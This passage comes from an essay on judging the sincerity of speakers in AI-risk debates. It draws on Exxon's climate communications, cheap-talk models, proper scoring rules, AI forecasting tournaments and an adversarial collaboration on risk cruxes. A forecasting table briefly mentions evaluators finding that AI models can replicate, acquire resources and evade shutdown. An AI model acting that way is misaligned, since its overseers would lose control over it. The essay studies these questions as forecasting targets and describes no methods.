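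The 80% figure depends on this choice. Without it, 61% of the internal documents that took a position both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, and only 17% acknowledged it without doubting it. An Exxon briefing from 1982, for instance, found no unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming yet, but estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm it by 1.3 to 3.1°C. Exxon's staff had accepted the theory cautiously. Even so, 78% of these internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming at least in part, compared with 19% of the advertorials, so the gap doesn't depend on how one treats early doubts.

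The company's scientific papers from the late 1990s and early 2000s contradicted its advertorials from the same years. In 1995 Mobil helped write an industry coalition's primer, which rejected contrarian arguments about warming. Two years later, Mobil told newspaper readers that "Scientists cannot predict with certainty if temperatures will increase". The words "with certainty" make that sentence hard to call false. But Mobil also wrote in the same advertisement that "we" still didn't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play, which is much harder to reconcile with the primer.

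ExxonMobil disputed the study. Vijay Swarup, a vice president, objected that it covered less than 3% of the advertorials and conflated Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. The second objection matters because, if Exxon's scientists accepted the theory while Mobil's advertisements cast doubt on it, neither company contradicted itself. In *Reply to Comment* (2020), Supran and Oreskes answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on human-caused warming. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report that noted considerable uncertainty but warned that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Their *Addendum* (2020) concluded that Mobil took part in mainstream climate research while running advertisements that challenged it, and that Exxon had also publicly spread doubt, so the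 finding held for each company separately.

Both sides had a stake in this dispute. ExxonMobil had paid for a critical review of the study, and Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. But Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind their judgments, so readers can check those judgments without having to trust either side.

Numbers are easier to compare than attitudes. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected 16 temperature projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% were consistent with later temperatures. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as in academic and government models.

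What the scientists thought of their forecasts at the time is better evidence of bad faith than the forecasts' accuracy in hindsight, because a company could sincerely distrust a good forecast. The uncertainty in their projections was about ±21%, close to the ±16% of independent academics and small enough to rule out the possibility that humans would cause no warming. Ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985 gave a median estimate of 2000, give or take five years, for when human-caused warming would become detectable. In 2004 the company was still saying publicly that uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role.

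Two statements in this study concern the same quantity but were made 33 years apart. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 600 and 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide because the models "simply are not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection put the difference at 1.3°C. Climate models had improved between the two statements, so the gap makes his claim of ignorance harder to defend, although a gap that long would normally excuse a change of view.

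The comparison was possible because journalists obtained private records in 2015, including a 1988 memo proposing to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The company's scientific papers were public all along, but few people outside universities would have read them. Outsiders who study an AI company usually have only its public statements, which are less likely to contradict each other because speakers know that anyone can compare them.

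Even when researchers have private records, much of what they find will be differences in emphasis. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, used software to compare the vocabulary of 180 documents and found that the company had publicly overused some terms and avoided others. It favored describing climate change as a "risk" and stressing consumers' "demand" for energy. Such choices can mislead people, but consumers do demand energy, and a company could say so without contradicting its scientists.

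### How a second audience changes a message

A claim that carries no direct penalty for lying can become believable when it is made to two audiences at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), by the economists Farrell and Gibbons, compares public messages with private ones. Suppose an AI company knows whether progress will be fast or slow. It wants investors to expect fast progress so that they will invest, and legislators to expect slow progress so that they will not regulate it. The invented figures below show what the company gains when its listeners believe the truth instead of the opposite.

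| What is true | Investors alone | Legislators alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress will be fast | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Progress will be slow | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Listeners can rely on the company only if it does better by telling the truth both when it expects fast progress and when it expects slow progress. In private, it would always tell investors that progress was fast and legislators that it was slow, so neither group would learn anything. In public, it has to give both groups the same message, and it does better by being honest in either case. Economists call this mutual discipline. In one-sided discipline, one audience could have believed the company even in private, and that audience's presence makes the company credible to the other as well.

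A second audience can also destroy credibility. Suppose the company gains 1 whenever a safety agency knows the truth about its model, because the agency helps to contain dangerous models and leaves safe ones alone. The agency can then believe what the company says in private. Now suppose investors are also listening, and the company gains 3 if they think the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, telling the truth gains the company 1 and loses it 3, so it would call the model safe regardless and its statement would be worthless. So a company that tells an agency more than it tells the public may be using the only channel in which it can be candid. But if it publicly calls the dangerous model safe, it has contradicted itself.

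This excuse has limits. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends Sobel and Crawford's model to several receivers and proves that a sender who can tell each of two audiences something informative in private can also tell them something informative in public. The public message may be vaguer, but a company in that position cannot claim that it had nothing credible to say publicly.

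The results change when speakers can prove what they say. *Lobbying with two audiences* shows that mutual discipline then disappears. In the example above, a company with proof of fast progress would show it to investors, who would take a lack of proof as a sign of slow progress, so the investors would no longer need legislators in the room. But a speaker may now be willing to reveal everything to each audience in private and not in public, and in that case the speaker always prefers to speak publicly. Insisting on speaking only in public can therefore be a way of revealing less.

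### Public submissions and survey answers about AI

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compared what 348 stakeholders wrote about AI with their survey answers. All had submitted both to the European Commission's public consultation on its planned AI law in 2020 and 2021. The survey questions covered safety, rights and explainability (whether people can get an explanation of what an AI system does). The researchers had a language model score each text from 0 to 5 on the same topics, standardised both sets of scores, and subtracted the survey score from the text score. Business associations had the largest positive gap, at +1.00, and public authorities had a gap of −0.70, but these groups had only 38 and 15 members.

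At first sight, business associations sounded more worried in their submissions than in the survey, the opposite of what the oil industry's example would suggest. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest this may be because businesses stress the risks of AI in public to present themselves as leaders on safety. But the two researchers decline to treat the gaps as evidence of strategic intent.

The researchers have good reason to be careful, because the language model's scores for safety concern had almost no correlation with the survey answers (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement), even though the model gave nearly identical scores on five separate runs. The scores and answers measured different things. The researchers had asked the model whether a text discussed safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. An association might write three pages about safety because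 the law was about safety, without being especially worried.

The gaps are also relative, because the researchers standardised both measures across the sample. A score of +1.00 means that associations ranked higher among the texts than among the survey answers, but it cannot show that they exaggerated. The survey answers were not private in the way that Exxon's memos were, since the researchers collected both the answers and the texts from a website where the Commission had released them.

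A language model could help someone sort thousands of statements by AI companies, but its consistency would not show that it had sorted them correctly. Supran and Oreskes agreed on the overall position of 89% of the documents they both coded, but two human readers can also make the same mistake. Their published quotations protect against this better than their rate of agreement does.

### Changing standards from one issue to another

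A speaker can tell every audience the same thing and still change her standards when the subject changes. In *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor* (2014), Scott Alexander described one version of this, the isolated demand for rigor, in which someone applies a strict standard only where it helps them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, who is famous for saying that nobody can step into the same river twice. If a rival told Heraclitus that his ox had changed since he bought it and so was no longer his, Heraclitus would quickly find a looser idea of sameness.

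A listener can test for a double standard by writing down the principle behind an objection and checking what else it would exclude. A skeptic might reject forecasts of an AI catastrophe because no one has past cases from which to calculate a frequency. If she also confidently predicts that regulation will make her country lose its lead in AI, she has no such frequency for that prediction either. An advocate of precaution might dismiss reassuring laboratory tests because models behave differently in the real world, while citing laboratory tests in which models misbehaved. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, would fail this test only if they relied on equally weak estimates elsewhere.

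Different standards of evidence are sometimes justified. As Miller argued about scientific dissent, people can reasonably ask for less evidence when a mistake in one direction would be much worse than a mistake in the other. But a speaker who gives that reason should also accept it when it favors her opponents.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related check for debates about enhancing human intelligence. Their check is to ask someone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she should explain why the present level is best. If she can't, she may have status quo bias, a preference for the current state of things just because it is current.

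Suppose someone opposes delaying new AI models by six months because the effects would be unpredictable. A questioner could ask her whether companies should release them six months earlier, with less testing. If she opposes that too, she needs a reason to prefer the current schedule. There may be a good one, such as avoiding disruption to existing plans. Not having one wouldn't show that she is protecting an interest, because a cautious official with nothing to gain might answer the same way. Asking whether she would trust the same method if its answer were unwelcome is a closer test of her motives. Someone who extrapolates a trend in AI capabilities while it is accelerating should also extrapolate it when it slows.

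A speaker can also change standards by defending a different claim from the one in dispute. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this tactic after the motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was pleasant land that was hard to defend, so its owners retreated to the motte, a fortified mound, when attacked. Similarly, the speaker makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats to a modest one (the motte) when someone objects, and returns to the bold one once the objector has gone.

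People can use any framing of AI risk this way. Someone who claims that "AI risk is unforeseeable, so legislators can do nothing useful" may retreat under questioning to "nobody can say exactly when a particular system will fail". Likewise, "the trends prove that superhuman AI will arrive by 2028" may become "AI is improving quickly". If the person then returns to the bold claim before a friendlier audience, with no new argument for it, that is evidence of bad faith. The retreat alone is not, since a person who has just lost an argument ought to make a more modest claim. This test applies only when the same person makes both claims, because in a large movement some members may sincerely believe the bold claim and others only the modest one.

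### Who passes and who fails

An insincere speaker can pass these tests by staying consistent. A communications department can approve one set of sentences about unpredictability and have every executive repeat them to investors, legislators and staff. If the executives privately believe the opposite and never write it down, outsiders will find no evidence of it. Motivated reasoners may also pass, because they believe what they are saying and have no need to change it.

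A candid speaker may fail a test of consistency. Suppose a researcher tells a journalist that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and tells a colleague the next day that it is 25%. The journalist may have asked about the next decade and the colleague about the century, but a reader who sees only the numbers will see a contradiction. Some honest people also change their minds often and think aloud as they do so.

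People who speak more also have more chances to contradict themselves. If an honest speaker has a 1% chance of an unexplained contradiction in each matched pair of statements, and the pairs are independent, a critic has a 5% chance of finding at least one in five pairs and a 63% chance in a hundred. The same contradiction is much weaker evidence in the second case, so anyone who reports one should also report how many pairs they compared.

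## What forecasts registered in advance can show

A company can keep its statements consistent more easily than it can control how a forecast turns out, because the outcome eventually depends on events outside the company. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. They could not all be right, but as long as they only wrote essays and gave interviews, nobody could easily show which of them were wrong.

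### Dates, probabilities and rules

A registered forecast is a dated, public probability for an event, with a rule for deciding whether it happened. Each part removes an excuse the speaker could use to deny being wrong. "AI will soon automate programming" can never be proved wrong, because it has no deadline. "There is a serious possibility of a disaster by 2030" has a deadline but fits either outcome, because it gives no number. The public record should include every forecast the speaker made on the subject. Otherwise she can make twenty and later mention only the best five.

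The rule for deciding whether a forecast came true is the hardest part to write. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey that includes AI experts. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Someone who had predicted early restrictions might have claimed a success, but the suspension didn't count under the rule because Anthropic had already released both models.

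Forecasts can also concern quantities. Metaculus shows an estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a question about a set of difficult mathematics problems. The true figure was about 40%, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The estimate is less impressive if the forecasters settled on it late, since by late December anyone could have looked up the current score.

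### Why the honest number scores best

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

Suppose an executive believes there is a 30% chance that her company's next model will fail a safety test, and she is tempted to announce 10%. If p is what she believes and r is what she announces, the score she should expect is:

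expected score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Her announcement doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she announces what she believes. Her expected score is 0.21 if she announces her real belief and 0.25 if she announces 10%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if, like this one, it makes the forecaster's real belief her best report. Many natural-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4r, so she would do best by announcing 0%.

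Honest forecasts score better only on average, and by a small margin. In the example, the model passes the test 70% of the time, and when it does, the dishonest forecast of 10% scores better than the honest 30%. She would have to distort about 84 independent forecasts in this way before her expected loss reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. Few executives publish even ten forecasts that can be scored. Because so many forecasts are needed, tournaments that identify superforecasters use many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions each, and Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann note that the original researchers gave the title to the top 2% of forecasters.

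She also has to care about the score. If she promised to give charity $1 million multiplied by her Brier score, announcing 10% would cost her an extra $40,000 on average, but she might happily pay that to delay an expensive regulation.

A scoring rule would do little against motivated reasoning, even if the forecaster cared about her score, because a motivated reasoner reports what she really believes. A poor score would show that her beliefs were inaccurate, but not why. Registered forecasts are more useful for catching insincerity when someone compares them with the forecaster's speeches. If she registers an 80% chance that AI will automate most of her company's research by 2028, she can't honestly tell legislators in the same month that nobody has any idea whether this will happen.

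### Paying people for correct answers

Stakes change what people say, at least in political surveys. US Republicans and Democrats often answer factual questions differently, such as whether the deficit rose under President Clinton. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered respondents small payments for correct answers, and also tried paying them to admit they didn't know. The gap between the parties shrank sharply. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna found a similar effect on reports about the state of the economy. They also found that asking people on screen to be accurate helped, and concluded that many partisans treat a factual question as an invitation to give an opinion.

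So some of the original disagreement was probably cheerleading. Some may also have been carelessness, since people have a reason to think harder when they are paid for right answers. People can say different things when accuracy is rewarded, and it mostly isn't in public statements about AI risk. If a campaigner and a skeptic gave closer forecasts once they knew they would be scored, listeners would have reason to discount their earlier statements.

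The result may not carry over to people with more at stake. Survey respondents gain little from a loyal answer, so a small payment can outweigh it. A founder whose fortune depends on how investors see AI would need a much larger one. The surveys also asked about facts that researchers could check immediately, while many AI forecasts take years to resolve.

### Explaining a miss

Tetlock later collected forecasts from political experts over many years, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he describes how they reacted when they were wrong. Few admitted it. Some said that the outcome they predicted had almost happened, or that it still would and only their timing was off. Others blamed a shock from outside politics, or said that politics was too unpredictable for one outcome to prove anything. Some defended the error by saying it was better to overestimate a threat than to underestimate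 it. Experts who had been right were much less inclined to wonder whether they had been lucky. Those who had been wrong also changed their minds less than their own earlier answers implied they should.

A forecaster who says that AI catastrophe is only delayed may be right, and so may a skeptic who says that a benchmark didn't measure anything important. A listener can ask the forecaster to register a new date, or the skeptic to name a benchmark that would count next time.

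Todd's account of his own misses is a useful comparison. He sits on the institute's panel, and in August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had scored 94%. He says he had assumed a rate of progress between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. He also hadn't realized that on these benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. Todd is assessing himself, but he identifies errors in his reasoning, and readers can check his later forecasts.

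### How far a forecast should move

Honest forecasters revise their numbers as news arrives. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, work out how much revision to expect. Square each change in the probability and add up the squares until the outcome is known. For someone who updates correctly, this total should on average equal her initial uncertainty:

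expected total squared movement = p(1 − p)

A good forecaster can't predict the direction of her own next revision. If she expected to raise her estimate next month, she should raise it now. When revisions are unpredictable in this way, their squares add up on average to the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p) for an event with probability p.

The squared changes in a forecast that starts at 20% should therefore add up to 0.16, on average. Suppose a forecaster's estimates go 20%, 60%, 20%, 60%, 20% and finally 0%, when the event fails to happen. Each of the four large swings adds 0.16 and the last step adds 0.04, for a total of 0.68.

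That is over four times the expected amount, but a single path proves little. If someone starts at 20% and hears no news until the outcome, her estimate falls to 0% four times in five, for a total of 0.04, and otherwise jumps to 100%, for a total of 0.64. The average is 0.16, but neither total is close to it. The forecaster with the large swings may also have been following real events, such as a company scheduling, cancelling and rescheduling a release.

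Over many questions, an average far above the expected amount suggests she overreacts to news or adjusts her numbers to please people. An average far below it suggests she moves too slowly or that her starting estimates were poor. But the test can miss outright stubbornness. Someone who said 20% every time and ignored all news until the outcome would still average 0.16 if a fifth of the events happened.

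In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single upward revision after a year of fast progress is reasonable. If the panel kept revising upward for years, its members should have made larger revisions at the start. But that conclusion would be tentative, because questions about AI progress tend to turn out the same way.

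### Forecasting for an audience

Publishing forecasts can also distort them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, analyse a forecaster who wants to seem well informed. If her audience takes her forecasts at face value, she does better by shifting them toward what everyone already expects, since an unusual forecast that fails makes her look ignorant. An audience that understands this incentive stops taking them at face value, and in equilibrium her forecasts become vague instead of biased toward the consensus, much like the reports of the company in Sobel and Crawford's model, which could credibly say only "low" or "high".

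Contests that reward only the winner produce the opposite distortion. A forecaster who agrees with everyone else has little chance of winning alone, so she exaggerates what sets her apart. An unknown commentator who predicts an AI disaster in a particular year may be making a similar gamble, since people will remember the prediction if it comes true and probably forget it otherwise. Dividing the prize money in proportion to points reduces this temptation. The human entrants in the 2026 Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in this way, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

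### Where the forecasters were wrong

The institute's largest test so far began in 2022, when 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

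| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

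Supporters of either the trend framing or the black swan framing could cite these results. AI's progress surprised most of the forecasters, which suggests it is hard to foresee. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends, which suggests they should have trusted the trends more. The evidence for this second point is limited, because the comparison covered all 38 questions, many of them about things that change slowly, and a formula that predicted no change did as well as the individuals.

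Members of the newer panel have made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them while earlier models had together solved three. The forecast was still much too low, but the jump in ability may have been smaller than it appears from the scores.

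In spring 2026 the institute asked for forecasts of the longest coding task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, double the figure at the survey's launch.

Forecasters did better elsewhere. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was basically right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch's writer suspects that some respondents didn't extend the existing trend.

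In Todd's tally of the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If he is right, the people with the most to gain from excitement about AI came closest. They may have seen internal results, or they may have been optimistic anyway and progress happened to be fast. In either case, we can't tell whether they were sincere. Many people with no obvious stake in slow progress also underestimated it, so the same error doesn't show that a skeptic had a motive.

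### From benchmarks to catastrophe

So far, the tournament offers no evidence that good forecasters of benchmarks are also good judges of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations near zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. With 38 questions, the accuracy scores may be too rough to reveal a modest relationship. The next large set of answers will arrive in 2030.

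There are also reasons to doubt that forecasting skill transfers to longer horizons or other subjects. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could foresee events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could foresee events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is far short of the decades involved in many arguments about AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who predicted AI's capabilities well have a worse record on politics and culture, and that these will increasingly determine how AI turns out. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political ones mostly didn't.

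Very small probabilities are nearly impossible to judge by their scores. The institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. For 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The second figure is more than twelve times the first, but either would get an almost perfect Brier score if no catastrophe happens. Each forecast also applies to only one pace of progress, so some will never be scored.

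Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. A speaker who considers AI harmless could register a much lower number now. Her forecast would test only part of her view, since such an event could occur without making human extinction more likely.

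Organisers can make a long-range question scorable by asking a slightly different one, but the answers may then be mistaken for answers to the original. One of the panel's questions asked how its members would later judge AI progress, and the institute at first reported the answers as probabilities for the progress itself. A critic who writes as titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that someone certain progress will be slow might still answer 70%, because she expects 30% of the panel to misjudge it. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. A listener who wants to know what a speaker believes should therefore check that the scored question asks about that belief.

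### Refusing to forecast

Someone who holds the black swan framing may decline to give any probability. Her refusal follows from her view, because she can't write a resolution rule for an event that nobody can describe. But refusing also suits anyone who just wants to avoid being proved wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of honest people who hold this view would refuse, and that 85% of motivated people would. A refusal would then lower a neutral listener's confidence in the speaker's honesty only from 50% to 45%. Bullock and colleagues paid people for answering "don't know", which suggests why a test should allow that answer. A test that rewards only definite answers pushes people who are honestly unsure into guessing.

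But her view still implies predictions that she can register. If the important developments in AI can't be foreseen, other people's forecasts should fail more often than those people expect. She could predict that at least 25 of the next 100 events to which a panel gives a 10% chance will happen, or that results will fall outside experts' 90% ranges at least 30% of the time. Her prediction has to exceed the normal failure rate, since about ten of those 100 events should happen even if the panel is perfectly calibrated. If she refuses to register even this kind of prediction, her refusal is harder to explain.

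She also needs to choose in advance which forecasts to count. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. As of September 2026, it had settled five of them, and one had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would be writing 90% of code and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a high failure rate among them is weak evidence about more careful forecasters. The institute's panel, for example, has mostly underestimated progress.

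If AI is unforeseeable, some advances should come earlier than forecast and others later. A skeptic who counts only the predictions that came true late or not at all is in effect claiming that progress will be slow, and she can put a date and a probability on that claim.

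## Whether the speaker says what would change their mind

A forecast shows what a speaker expects, but not how much the outcome would affect her view of the risk. A skeptic might predict next year's coding benchmarks accurately and still think they have nothing to do with catastrophe. A listener can find out what she considers relevant by asking what would change her mind.

### What a usable answer contains

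The answer "I'd worry if AI became dangerous" doesn't help, because it restates the question. A better answer would be: "If an independent evaluator reports by the end of 2028 that an AI model can copy itself onto outside servers without help, I'll raise my estimate of an AI catastrophe this century from 1% to 3%." In a stated condition like this one, the speaker says in advance what observation would change her view and by how much.

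Like a registered forecast, it names an observation and a date, but it also gives a direction and a size. Without the direction, she could welcome the report as good news, because the evaluators had caught the problem in time. Without the size, "it would concern me" might mean a move from 1% to 1.1%.

A speaker who names an observation that would change her mind should also say how likely she thinks it is. A skeptic who would change her mind only if an AI destroyed a city by 2028 risks very little by saying so, because she is sure it won't happen. Even a good condition is only a promise when she states it, so listeners learn more when the date arrives and they can see whether she keeps it.

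### Falsifiability and honest revision

The idea that speakers should say what would change their minds owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he contrasted Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight bends by a specific amount near the sun, so astronomers could have refuted it during the eclipse of 1919. Adler's theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one, since each might be overcoming feelings of inferiority.

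People on either side of the AI debate can fall into Adler's habit. An advocate of precaution can treat a model's misbehavior as proof of danger and its good behavior as a sign that it is hiding something. A skeptic can treat a failed test as proof that AI is weak and a passed test as proof that the test was easy.

But nobody should have to abandon a view after one failed prediction. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the planet's position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to it. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it.

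The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists should judge a whole research programme, meaning a core of ideas that its supporters protect by changing the assumptions around it. He called a programme progressive if those changes led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only explained away failures. When Uranus's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune close to where they had predicted. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found it.

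Le Verrier seems to have been as sincere about Vulcan, which doesn't exist, as he was about Neptune, so a failing programme doesn't prove bad faith. Lakatos even allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, provided they didn't deny its poor record. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to replace programmers by 2025 and now says that AI systems need better memory first. If she predicts what they will be able to do a year after their memory improves, she gives critics a new chance to refute her. If she only moves the date, listeners can at least check whether she admits that she missed the last one.

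### The coherence rule

A speaker's conditions also have to fit together. Her estimate today must equal the weighted average of the estimates she might hold later:

estimate now = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. She gives a certain test result a 20% chance and says it would raise her estimate to 3%. Her estimate if the result doesn't occur is then already fixed:

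1% = 0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 0.5%

If the result doesn't appear, her estimate must fall to 0.5%. If she says that the result would alarm her but its absence wouldn't reassure her at all, she is incoherent. Her estimate would be 3% in one case and 1% in the other, and the weighted average is 1.4%, so she should be saying 1.4% already. For the same reason, good behavior and bad behavior can't both count as signs of danger, because an estimate can't rise in both cases.

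*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an article on the reasoning forum LessWrong, says that "absence of evidence is evidence of absence", though it may be very weak evidence. If the skeptic gives an event one chance in a thousand and says it would raise her estimate from 1% to 30%, its absence lowers her estimate only to 0.97%. In conversation she could fairly say that its absence wouldn't reassure her. A listener can't tell whether she is being incoherent without asking how likely she thinks the event is.

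Breaking the rule is a mistake in arithmetic, which honest people make too. Her response when someone points it out is more informative. She could reasonably lower one number or raise another. Refusing to change any of them would suggest that she chose the numbers for their effect.

### An experiment in finding shared conditions

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to look together for conditions that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's positions fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their views.

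The researchers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended this group. The researchers expected its members to put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, above 10%.

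Over eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls in opposing pairs. Skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants a median of 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of this small convergence came from outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk that spring.

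Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments in terms close to the other's own. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", near-term events that would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They turned the best into forecasting questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. The table shows each group's median answers to four of these questions.

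| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
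| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI systems safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

Each person's answers obey the coherence rule because the researchers asked only for the estimate if the event happened and inferred the estimate if it didn't. The medians in a row don't have to obey the rule, since they can come from different people.

The best shared crux was whether evaluators would report the dangerous abilities. In a typical pair, the skeptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators report the abilities, the pair moves to 0.22% and 30.5%, and the gap widens to about 30 points. If evaluators don't, the pair moves to 0.196% and 19.4%, and the gap narrows to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators will report the abilities. The average gap afterwards is then about 21.7 points, one point less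 than before. On the logarithmic measure of disagreement they used, the question closes 5.35% of the gap, which they translate into 1.2 points.

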